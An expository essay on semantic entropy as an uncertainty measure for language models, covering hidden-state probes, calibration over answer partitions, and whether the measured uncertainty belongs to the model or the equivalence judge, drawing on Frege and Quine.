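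Li and colleagues raised Alpaca-30B's average consistency to over 90% by fine-tuning it on cases where its answers and verdicts already agreed. This has limited use for measuring uncertainty because the fine-tuning changes how the model answers as well as how it judges, so the resulting score applies to a different generating model.

A model isn't always lenient towards its own output. *Can LLMs Reason Like Automated Theorem Provers for Rust Verification?* (2026) measured how often language models accepted incorrect proofs about computer programs. GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 all accepted incorrect proofs less often when the proofs came from their own model family, although for GPT-5 mini the difference was only 0.8 percentage points. GPT-5.2 accepted no incorrect proofs from any family. These results may not apply to judging whether two answers mean the same.

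Self-judging would succeed if the model's verdicts gave the same partition of answers however the prompt was worded, and if the model also used answers in the same group alike in other tasks. Suppose a model labels "1998" and "1 October 1998" as the same answer to a question about a launch date. The experimenter could then ask, after each answer, whether the launch came before 15 September 1998. If the model outputs "no" after the full date but "I can't tell" after the year, it uses the two answers differently despite having matched them. The experimenter would still have to choose the follow-up questions, and questions about years would give a coarser partition than questions about days.

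### Reading the score from hidden states

Another approach is to look for the grouping in the model's hidden states. Comparing the hidden states of two answers directly is unreliable, since Hoche and colleagues found that contradictory answers with the same ending had very similar states. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, instead trained a simple classifier, or probe, to predict a question's semantic entropy from a single hidden state.

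1. The model answers the question once, and the researchers save its hidden state at a chosen layer and token.
2. The model then gives ten sampled answers. An outside judge groups them, and the researchers compute the discrete semantic entropy.
3. A threshold turns the entropy into a label, "high" or "low". They choose the threshold that makes the scores within each group as close as possible to the group's average.
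4. A logistic regression learns to predict the label from the hidden state.

Training the probe requires only questions, not their correct answers. Once trained, it needs one answer instead of ten. If it reads the hidden state at the last token of the question, it can make a prediction before the model writes anything.

In tests with short answers, four models and four datasets, the probes predicted the labels with AUROCs between 0.7 and 0.95. These AUROCs measure how well the probes separate high from low entropy, not wrong answers from right ones. Probes usually worked better on later layers, and they worked slightly less well on the state before the answer than on the state at its end. When Kossen and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B passages containing the answers to TriviaQA questions, the model's average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions also fell, although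 it had been trained without passages.

The probes also helped find wrong answers. On the datasets used for training, they did about as well as probes trained directly on right and wrong answers. On new datasets, they did better than those probes by 2 to 11 points of AUROC on average, depending on the model, but they didn't match semantic entropy computed from ten samples.

*SEReDeEP* (2025) uses these probes to check answers based on retrieved documents. *Beyond Tokens* (2026) uses hidden states to predict the total probability of a meaning across its wordings. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) tests early, middle and late layers of a model that has just read web-search results, again using labels from thresholded semantic entropy. All three predict a quantity that depends on a prior grouping of answers.

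### The probe inherits the judge's partition

Kossen and colleagues suggest that semantic entropy is easier to predict than correctness because it is "a more model-internal characteristic". But their semantic entropy labels depended on the model used to judge which answers meant the same, which was DeBERTa for short answers and GPT-3.5 for long ones.

In the composers' birthplace examples, the Vienna question has higher semantic entropy than the Graz question when the judge uses mutual entailment, but lower when the judge compares only countries. If the threshold falls between the two scores each time, the "high" and "low" labels swap. The probe then learns to make opposite predictions from the same model hidden states.

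More generally, let $h$ be the hidden state, $\mathrm{SE}_J(x)$ the score for question $x$ with judge $J$, and $\gamma$ the threshold. With enough data, an ideal probe would learn

$$\Pr\bigl(\mathrm{SE}_J(x)>\gamma \mid h\bigr)$$

Changing $J$ changes the event whose probability the probe learns. The probe reproduces the judge's errors that are predictable from $h$ and averages over the rest.

*Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) audited the clusters that a large DeBERTa model formed from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers to 100 questions. The clustering was 94% accurate, and most of the mistakes came from separating refusals that expressed the same lack of information in different words. These mistakes may be predictable. If the hidden state shows that a refusal is coming, a probe trained on entropy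 labels from such clusters could learn to predict high entropy for it, even though all ten refusals mean the same thing.

A probe can also do well without any information about which answers are equivalent. For Llama-2-7B on BioASQ, the probe's AUROC was very high even in early layers. Kossen and colleagues attribute this to the dataset's many yes-or-no questions, whose answers have few possible meanings and so tend to have low entropy. A probe can predict many of the labels just by recognising such questions.

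The probe also outputs only one number per question, not a partition of the answers. Ten answers in clusters of 7 and 3 have a semantic entropy of 0.611 nats no matter which three are in the smaller cluster. The hidden states would supply an equivalence relation only if we could tell from them whether two particular answers mean the same, without training on an outside judge's verdicts.

A more modest test would be to train probes on the same hidden states with labels from several judges. If one judge's labels were much easier to predict, and simple cues such as the type of question didn't explain why, this would be some evidence that the model represents that judge's distinctions. If all the labels were about equally easy to predict, the hidden states would provide no evidence for one judge over another.

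The experimenter also chooses the layer, the token and the threshold. For their main comparisons, Kossen and colleagues joined the states of five neighbouring layers that had performed well. The threshold mattered less, since splitting the questions into equal halves worked almost as well.

### Calibration relative to a collapsing function

A model's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right. For example, 70% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 70% should be correct. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) define a version of calibration that depends on how one groups the answers. Their collapsing function $B$ takes a question $x$ and an answer $s$ and assigns the answer to a class, as a judge does. The probability of a class is again the sum of the probabilities of its strings.

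The model's semantic confidence is the probability of its most likely class, and the model counts as right if the reference answer falls in that class. The model is calibrated relative to $B$ if, at every level of confidence, the share of questions it gets right equals that confidence. The definition allows any $B$, including one unrelated to meaning.

Language models learn to predict tokens, so it isn't obvious why they should be calibrated over classes of whole answers. The explanation starts from the training loss, which is the average negative log-probability of the reference text. Suppose that on some questions the top class has probability $c$ but is right with frequency $a$. We multiply the probability of every string in that class by $e^{\tau}$ and rescale so that the probabilities again sum to one. The average loss changes by

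$$\ln(1-c+c\,e^{\tau})-a\tau$$

At $\tau=0$ the slope of this expression is $c-a$. If the model is overconfident ($c>a$), a small negative $\tau$ reduces the loss. With $c=0.7$ and $a=0.6$, the best adjustment lowers the confidence to 0.6 and reduces the loss by about 0.023 nats per question. An adjustment can reduce the loss whenever $c$ and $a$ differ, but not when they are equal. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated relative to $B$ exactly when no such adjustment lowers its loss, even if $\tau$ can vary with the confidence.

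The rest of their explanation is partly conjecture. They assume that ordinary pretraining finds any such improvement that is easy to learn. An adjustment should be easy to learn if the model can predict, from the question alone, how its answers will be distributed over the classes. To make "Paris" answers less likely by the right amount, for instance, the model has to start adjusting its probabilities at the first token, before the wording is fixed.

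By this argument, a base model, which has had only pretraining, should be calibrated when it answers directly. Further training with reinforcement learning or on human preferences uses a different loss, so the argument no longer applies. It may also fail for chain-of-thought answers, in which the model writes out its reasoning first, because the final answer may be hard to predict before the reasoning is complete.

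Nakkiran and colleagues ran over 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions. They sampled 50 answers per question.

| Setting | Expected to be calibrated? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, direct answer | Yes | Nearly always well calibrated, regardless of size |
| Instruction-tuned model | Not necessarily | Often overconfident |
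| Base model, chain of thought on mathematics | Not necessarily | Underconfident |

Instruction-tuned models were also poorly calibrated when they used chain of thought on mathematics. They were underconfident on the grade-school problems of GSM8K and overconfident on the harder set. They were underconfident on GSM8K because the most common final answer is nearly always right, but many samples end in other answers.

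A comparison of three versions of Mistral-7B supports the explanation based on the training loss. The base model and a version fine-tuned on example answers were both trained with the usual loss, and both were better calibrated than a version further trained on preferences between answers.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested more directly whether models can predict their own classes. They trained LoRA adapters on five sizes of Qwen2.5 to output the final answer immediately, with the same probabilities as the original model, using GSM8K and all three styles of answer (a word or phrase, a sentence, and chain of thought). The original model was well calibrated where the adapter closely matched its distribution. The adapters did worst on chain-of-thought answers and on the smallest model's full-sentence answers, where the original models were also poorly calibrated.

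### Does calibration single out a partition?

The theory predicts when a model will be calibrated over a given partition, but researchers still have to choose the partition. For factual questions, Nakkiran and colleagues used another language model, Qwen3-14B, to decide whether two answers were equivalent and to extract short answers from full sentences. For mathematics, they mostly used a program that finds and compares the final answers.

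Calibration alone can't show that a model tracks a partition. Putting every answer in one class gives perfect calibration, because the confidence is always 1 and the reference answer always falls in that class.

A model can also be calibrated over two useful partitions at once. Suppose that for each question in a set about dates, it gives one day a probability of 0.6, another day in the same year 0.3, and a day in a different year 0.1. If the most probable day is right 60% of the time and the most probable year 90%, the model is calibrated by both day and year. Its semantic entropy is 0.898 nats by day and 0.325 nats by year, and calibration gives no reason to prefer either partition.

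If a model is calibrated over years but not over days, the reference answers may be the cause. The reference for the BSkyB question gave only the year, so a collapsing function that separates years from full dates would count the model's full date as wrong, even if its probabilities for days matched the facts. The training method may also be the cause, since preference training can make a model overconfident without changing which answers it treats as equivalent.

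Good calibration over a partition doesn't validate the semantic entropy computed from it, because the calibration test uses only the probability of the top class. Two classes with probability 0.5 each have an entropy of 0.693 nats. If ten classes with probability 0.05 each replace the second class, the entropy rises to 1.844 nats, but the top class still has probability 0.5. Nakkiran and colleagues say that calibration of the full distribution is too strong to expect in general. They also expect exceptions to good calibration on questions unlike the training data, such as TruthfulQA's questions about popular misconceptions.

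A better test of whether a model tracks meaning would include a scrambled partition as a control. It would have as many classes as the semantic partition, with similar probabilities, but would assign strings to them arbitrarily, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" might be in different classes. If the model could predict its own distribution over the semantic classes and was calibrated over them, but did much worse on the scrambled classes, that would be evidence that its probabilities are organised by meaning. The test still wouldn't show whether to group dates by day or by year, since a model could pass with either.

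## Is the measured uncertainty the model's or the judge's?

Someone has to choose what counts as the same answer, whether one asks a model about its own answers, trains a probe on its hidden states or tests its calibration. It is therefore unclear whose uncertainty a semantic entropy score describes. Farquhar and colleagues attribute it to the generating model, writing that a low score shows the model "is confident about the meaning". One could also attribute it to the judge, or to the two together.

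Suppose we ask a model who wrote *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, and it answers "Mark Twain" half the time and "Samuel Clemens", Twain's real name, the other half. The semantic entropy is 0 nats if the judge recognises that both names refer to the same man and 0.693 nats if it doesn't.

We can't tell from either figure whether the model treats Twain and Clemens as one man. Two models could both give this even split. One might use the names interchangeably everywhere else and give the same birthplace for both. The other might give them different birthplaces and, if asked, describe a meeting between them. A judge that sees only the answers to the authorship question has to give both models the same score, because those answers are identical.

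| | Judge merges the names | Judge separates the names |
|---|---|---|
| Model uses the names interchangeably | 0 nats | 0.693 nats |
| Model treats them as two men | 0 nats | 0.693 nats |

For finding wrong answers, 0 is the better score in both rows, because both names are correct. But a score that shows whether the model is uncertain between two candidates would have to differ between the rows, and neither judge produces one.

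### The case for the judge

Kuhn and colleagues themselves supply the main premise of this position. They describe meaning as "an invariance in output-space which is not present in the model specification", and introduce the equivalence relation as a placeholder that they later implement with an entailment test.

In Kuhn and colleagues' mathematics, an event is a set of strings. The generating model determines the probability of every event, while the judge determines which events remain after answers are merged. If the only possible strings are "Mark Twain" and "Samuel Clemens", there are four events: neither string, "Mark Twain", "Samuel Clemens", and one or the other. Merging the names leaves only the first and last events, which have probabilities 0 and 1. Kuhn and colleagues call the reduced collection a sub-σ-algebra, which is a smaller set of events that is still closed under "not",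 "and" and "or".

The score depends on both the model and the judge. The model's output is the same in both columns of the table, so the difference in score comes from the judge. But if we keep one judge and replace a model that is split evenly between Twain and Herman Melville with one that is split 9 to 1, the score falls from 0.693 to 0.325. The score's dependence on the judge therefore doesn't show that the uncertainty belongs to the judge, because the same reasoning would assign it to the model.

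The argument would also imply that the model's token probabilities aren't its own, since they depend on sampling settings, though nobody attributes them to a judge. Farquhar and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1 and discarded improbable tokens, while Kuhn and colleagues got their best results at a temperature of 0.5, which squares each token's probability and rescales. If a model gives two one-token answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, these become 0.988 and 0.012, and the entropy falls from 0.325 to 0.066 nats. It would be odd to conclude that the uncertainty belongs to the temperature setting, but "the model's probabilities" already means its probabilities under particular settings.

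Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* that most uncertainty scores for language models are a form of unsupervised clustering, which sorts data into groups without any labels to show which grouping is right. If so, no measure computed from the data alone can identify the true grouping. Researchers also can't observe how uncertain a model ought to be, so they check instead whether the score predicts wrong answers.

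Chen and colleagues also compared which questions different methods flag as uncertain. Using Qwen2.5-32B and a set of school science questions, they took the 10% of questions with the highest uncertainty under each method. Of the questions that either semantic entropy or a graph-based score flagged, only 13.4% appeared on both lists. For semantic entropy and the model's own estimate of whether its answer is true, the figure was 8.0%. Since the lists are equally long, the first pair shared about 24% of their questions and the second about 15%, where chance would give 10%. This comparison doesn't isolate the judge's effect, because the methods differ in much more than how they group answers.

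They also write that a bad clustering splits a single consistent belief into spurious groups and so inflates the score. This assumes that the model had a single belief, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that there is no ground truth for choosing between groupings. Calling a clustering bad requires a standard for sameness, such as what the words mean in public use or what the user needs to know.

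### The case for the model

The measured uncertainty can be seen as the model's, and the judge as an instrument for measuring it, like a thermometer in water. The model assigns probabilities to strings, and the judge identifies what those strings mean.

Farquhar and colleagues do not use this comparison, but it fits their aims. They want to estimate how the model's answers are distributed over meanings, "insofar as that is possible", while accepting that the model natively represents tokens. They think the success of semantic entropy suggests that language models are better at knowing what they don't know than earlier work had claimed, although the models "don't know they know".

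This position assumes that meaning is public. A speaker who says that Samuel Clemens wrote the novel has named Mark Twain, whether or not she knows they are the same person. On this view, a judge that treats the two names as different answers has made a measurement error, and the correct score is 0.

An instrument also needs something to check it against. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) uses a map specified in advance to turn a model's word probabilities into probabilities over meaningful states, then compares the result with target probabilities on new cases. The average difference was about 0.04 on the Jensen–Shannon measure, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. Sets of states built to contain the right one 90% of the time contained it in 94% of new cases for one fitted model and 90% for the other. The entropy of the raw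 words had almost no correlation with the target uncertainty.

These results show that a fixed map can work as a measuring instrument when there is a target to check it against. The paper limits the results to its own experimental design and reports that the order of the evidence still affected the scores, although rewording did not. For an ordinary question, such as who wrote a novel, there is no independent record of how a model's probability is divided among meanings, so nobody can calibrate the judge this way.

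The comparison with thermometers also fails because a score based on names has no fixed equivalent in a score based on people, whereas a Celsius reading always converts to the same Fahrenheit reading. If answers split evenly between "Mark Twain" and "Samuel Clemens", the score is 0.693 by name but 0 by person, because both names refer to the same man. If they split evenly between "Mark Twain" and "Herman Melville", the score is 0.693 either way. Judges that compare names therefore measure a different quantity from judges that compare people.

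### The case for the pair

Semantic entropy can be understood as a fact about the model's answers, relative to a particular standard for which answers mean the same. An unemployment rate is similar. Statisticians have to decide whether a student who wants weekend work counts as unemployed, and the rate depends on their decision, but it still describes the country rather than the statisticians.

This suggests writing the score as $\mathrm{SE}(p,R)$, where $p$ is the model's distribution over strings under given sampling settings and $R$ is the relation someone wants to apply. The judge $J$ is whatever applies $R$ in practice, with more or less success. Two kinds of difference then come apart:

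$$\underbrace{\mathrm{SE}(p,J)-\mathrm{SE}(p,R)}_{\text{the judge's error}}\qquad\qquad \underbrace{\mathrm{SE}(p,R)-\mathrm{SE}(p,R')}_{\text{a change of definition}}$$

A judge that separates Twain from Clemens overstates the score by 0.693 nats if $R$ is "names the same man", and one that merges them understates it by the same amount if $R$ is "gives the same name". The lawyer's and the historian's scores for BSkyB's launch date, by contrast, differ only because they use different definitions.

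So the score describes the model together with a relation that defines which answers mean the same, and the judge is the instrument that applies this relation. This view keeps what is right in each of the other positions, but it makes a phrase like "the model's uncertainty about who wrote the book" incomplete until somebody says what counts as the same answer.

Kuhn and colleagues argued, as the 2024 study later did, that fixing the model and its use settles much of the question of which answers mean the same, even though theories of meaning are contested. The Twain case supports this. A librarian shelving the novel with the author's other works needs to know which person wrote it, so the right score is 0. A bibliographer asking what name is on the title page needs the name itself, so the right score is 0.693, and half of the answers are wrong.

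But the setting determines only what the user needs. A model that treats Twain and Clemens as two men does so whether the user is a librarian or a bibliographer. Kuhn and colleagues also warn against careless comparisons between very different models and settings, where $R$ may change along with $p$.

### Frege's problem and the objects of belief

Philosophers have argued about cases like Twain's since Gottlob Frege raised the problem in 1892. If two names refer to the same thing, it seems that swapping them should never make a true sentence false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Problem* gives an example where the swap works. Istanbul is Constantinople and Istanbul straddles Europe and Asia, so Constantinople does too. But swapping names seems to fail for beliefs, because a reader can believe that Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn* and doubt that Samuel Clemens did.

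The dispute is over how finely to divide propositions, the things people believe. Robert Stalnaker defended a coarse view in *Inquiry* (1984), on which a proposition is the set of possible worlds in which it is true. On a widely held account of names, "Twain" and "Clemens" stand for the same man in every possible world. The two sentences about the novel are then true in the same worlds and express one proposition. Stalnaker says the doubting reader is ignorant about the names and has not ruled out worlds in which they belong to different men.

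Critics of coarse views reply that this is not enough. In *Frege's Puzzle and the Objects of Credence* (2011), David Chalmers argued from probability. A credence is a degree of belief, and a credence function assigns one number to each proposition. Suppose the reader's credence is 0.95 that Twain wrote the novel and 0.3 that Clemens did. If both sentences express one proposition, the function would have to assign it two numbers. *Probability and Propositions* describes such cases as a probabilistic version of Frege's puzzle and concludes that Bayesian theories of belief need finer propositions. Chalmers builds these from scenarios that reasoning alone cannot rule out, including some in which Twain and Clemens are two men.

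Some defenders of the coarse view, as Jesse Fitts explains, say that a person can take the same proposition in different ways, or "guises", and so believe it under one guise and doubt it under another. Fitts also argues that Chalmers misdescribes the view he attacks. Another reply is that the propositions in a credence function belong to a theorist's model of the believer and need not be what she believes.

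The mathematics of probability does not decide between the algebra of names and the algebra of people, because both satisfy its rules. Wolfgang Schwarz points out that if degrees of belief are to behave like probabilities, their objects should form a Boolean algebra, which is a collection closed under "not", "and" and "or". One can represent its members as sets of worlds, but this leaves open what the worlds are and how finely to tell them apart. A theorist therefore has to choose which collection of propositions to use, and so does a user of semantic entropy.

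#### Output probabilities are not credences

These philosophers were writing about people's beliefs, so applying their arguments to sampled answers takes a further step. That step reveals a problem with both of the judges' scores.

Someone might assign 80% to one man with both names having written the novel, 10% to there being two men of whom Twain wrote it, and 10% to there being two men of whom Clemens wrote it. Her credence that Twain wrote it is then 90%, and so is her credence that Clemens wrote it. These add up to 180%, which is consistent because both can be true. The entropy over her three possibilities is 0.639 nats, which is neither 0 nor 0.693.

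If we asked her the question many times, she might answer "Mark Twain" half the time and "Samuel Clemens" the other half. Someone who was certain that they were the same man might do so too. How often a speaker gives an answer is therefore not her credence in it, unless the answers exclude one another. A judge that treats the two names as mutually exclusive answers reports an uncertainty that neither speaker has. The same applies to a language model, whether or not it has anything we should call belief.

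#### Would more behaviour settle it?

We could tell the two imaginary models apart by asking more questions, since one of them gives Twain and Clemens different birthplaces. But W. V. Quine argued in *Word and Object* (1960) that behaviour can never settle meaning completely. In his example, a linguist hears a speaker say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit", but it could also mean "undetached part of a rabbit", because wherever there is one there is the other. The linguist can make either translation fit everything the speaker is disposed to say by adjusting the translations of other words.

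If Quine is right, more than one map from strings to meanings would fit even a table of a model's output probabilities for every possible prompt. But these maps can agree on which answers to group together, and semantic entropy depends on meaning only through that grouping. For example, two utterances of "gavagai" have the same meaning whether the word stands for rabbits or for their parts.

Quine allowed a behavioural test for a single speaker, under which two sentences mean the same if the same circumstances prompt the speaker to assent to both. The equivalent for a language model is the follow-up test described earlier for "1998" and "1 October 1998", but the resulting partition still depends on the questions the experimenter chooses.

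Quine also doubted that there is a sharp line between what is true by meaning and what is true as a matter of fact. This matters for judges because, as in the Twain case, merging two names can take knowledge of literary history as well as English. A judge can therefore raise a model's semantic entropy because it lacks a fact, or lower it because it has information the model lacks.

### Disagreement is not reliability

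Even when everyone accepts the relation and the judge applies it correctly, the score measures only how much the model's answers disagree. Hoche and colleagues cite a May 2026 working paper by Hoche, Corlay and others, *Position: Semantic Uncertainty Measures Disagreement, Not Reliability*, for the view that semantic disagreement should not be confused directly with reliability.

Chen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, reasoning that a model's consistent answers are stable but not necessarily true. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* examines cases where a model repeats the same wrong answer across samples. When the model's own samples agree, answers from different models disagree more if that answer is wrong. The paper adds this disagreement as an extra uncertainty term, using only text from a small group of similarly sized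 models.

When the model repeats an error, as in the ten answers of "Sydney", a score of 0 still correctly describes its answers as agreeing. If the question is which man wrote the novel, the score of 0.693 nats for "Twain" and "Clemens" misdescribes the answers, because both names refer to the same man.

Comparing several models also depends on the judge. If one model always says "Mark Twain" and another always says "Samuel Clemens", each has a semantic entropy of 0 under any judge that groups identical strings. But under a judge that compares names, the two models would disagree completely.

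### Robustness as a criterion

One possible way to separate the model's share of the uncertainty from the judge's is to check whether a finding holds under every defensible judge. If it does, we can attribute it to the model without mentioning a judge. If it holds under only some, we have to say which.

Neither Kuhn and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues propose this test. It resembles sensitivity analysis in statistics, where researchers repeat a calculation under different assumptions. It also resembles Kit Fine's 1975 account of vagueness, on which a vague statement is true if it is true under every acceptable way of making it precise.

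Suppose that a model answers each of three questions ten times.

| Question | Answers | Score by name | Score by person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote *Huckleberry Finn*? | "Mark Twain" 5, "Samuel Clemens" 5 | 0.693 nats | 0 nats |
| Who wrote *Moby-Dick*? | "Herman Melville" 6, "Nathaniel Hawthorne" 4 | 0.673 nats | 0.673 nats |
| Who wrote *Jane Eyre*? | "Charlotte Brontë" 10 | 0 nats | 0 nats |

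The model's measured uncertainty is higher for *Moby-Dick* than for *Jane Eyre* with both judges, so that comparison is robust. The order of *Huckleberry Finn* and *Moby-Dick* depends on the judge. The criterion therefore gives a partial ranking that leaves some pairs of questions unordered.

With many judges, one can bound the scores using a strict and a loose partition, much as the credal method does with five versions of one model. The strict partition merges two answers only if every judge accepts the match, while the loose one needs only one judge to accept it. Every judge's score lies between the entropies of these two partitions, but the bounds can be much wider than the actual range of scores. Suppose three answers have a third of the samples each, one judge merges the first with the second, and another merges the second with the third. Both scores are 0.637 nats, while the bounds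 are 0 and 1.099. With only a few judges, it is better to compute each score and report the lowest and the highest.

#### Which judges are defensible?

The criterion needs a minimum standard for judges. If it allowed any judge, it would have to allow one that treats all answers as meaning the same, and then no question would count as robustly more uncertain than another.

A judge could be required to separate answers that nearly all informed people regard as conflicting, and to merge answers that differ only in wording. The second requirement can be hard to meet. Hoche, Bursuc and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in LVLMs with Semantic Gaussian Processes*, a paper on models that process images, describe existing clustering methods as often fragile and highly sensitive to small changes in phrasing.

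These requirements depend on a view of sameness, so applying the criterion still involves choosing one. But people have to agree only about the clear cases and can leave the contested ones open. The reply from Kuhn and colleagues helps here, because knowing how the answers will be used rules out more judges. For the librarian, a judge that compares names is not defensible, so the score of 0 for *Huckleberry Finn* becomes robust.

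#### What robustness leaves out

Judges can agree because they make the same mistake. For example, two entailment models trained on the same sentence pairs may both fail to connect an author with a little-known pen name. Adding a third model of the same kind would make the result look more reliable without making it more accurate.

Agreement among well-informed judges also doesn't show how the model uses the names. They would all assign zero semantic entropy to the model that treats Twain and Clemens as two men. We can conclude that its answers always name the same man, but not that it treats both names as his.

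Even when two judges measure different entropies, the difference can reflect something about the model. This model alternates between two names for the same person, which distinguishes it from a model that always says "Mark Twain". By the chain rule, its entropy of 0.693 nats by name is the sum of 0 nats by person and 0.693 nats from variation in what to call him. The librarian and the bibliographer can both accept all three figures as facts about the model's answers and disagree only about which one to call its uncertainty.
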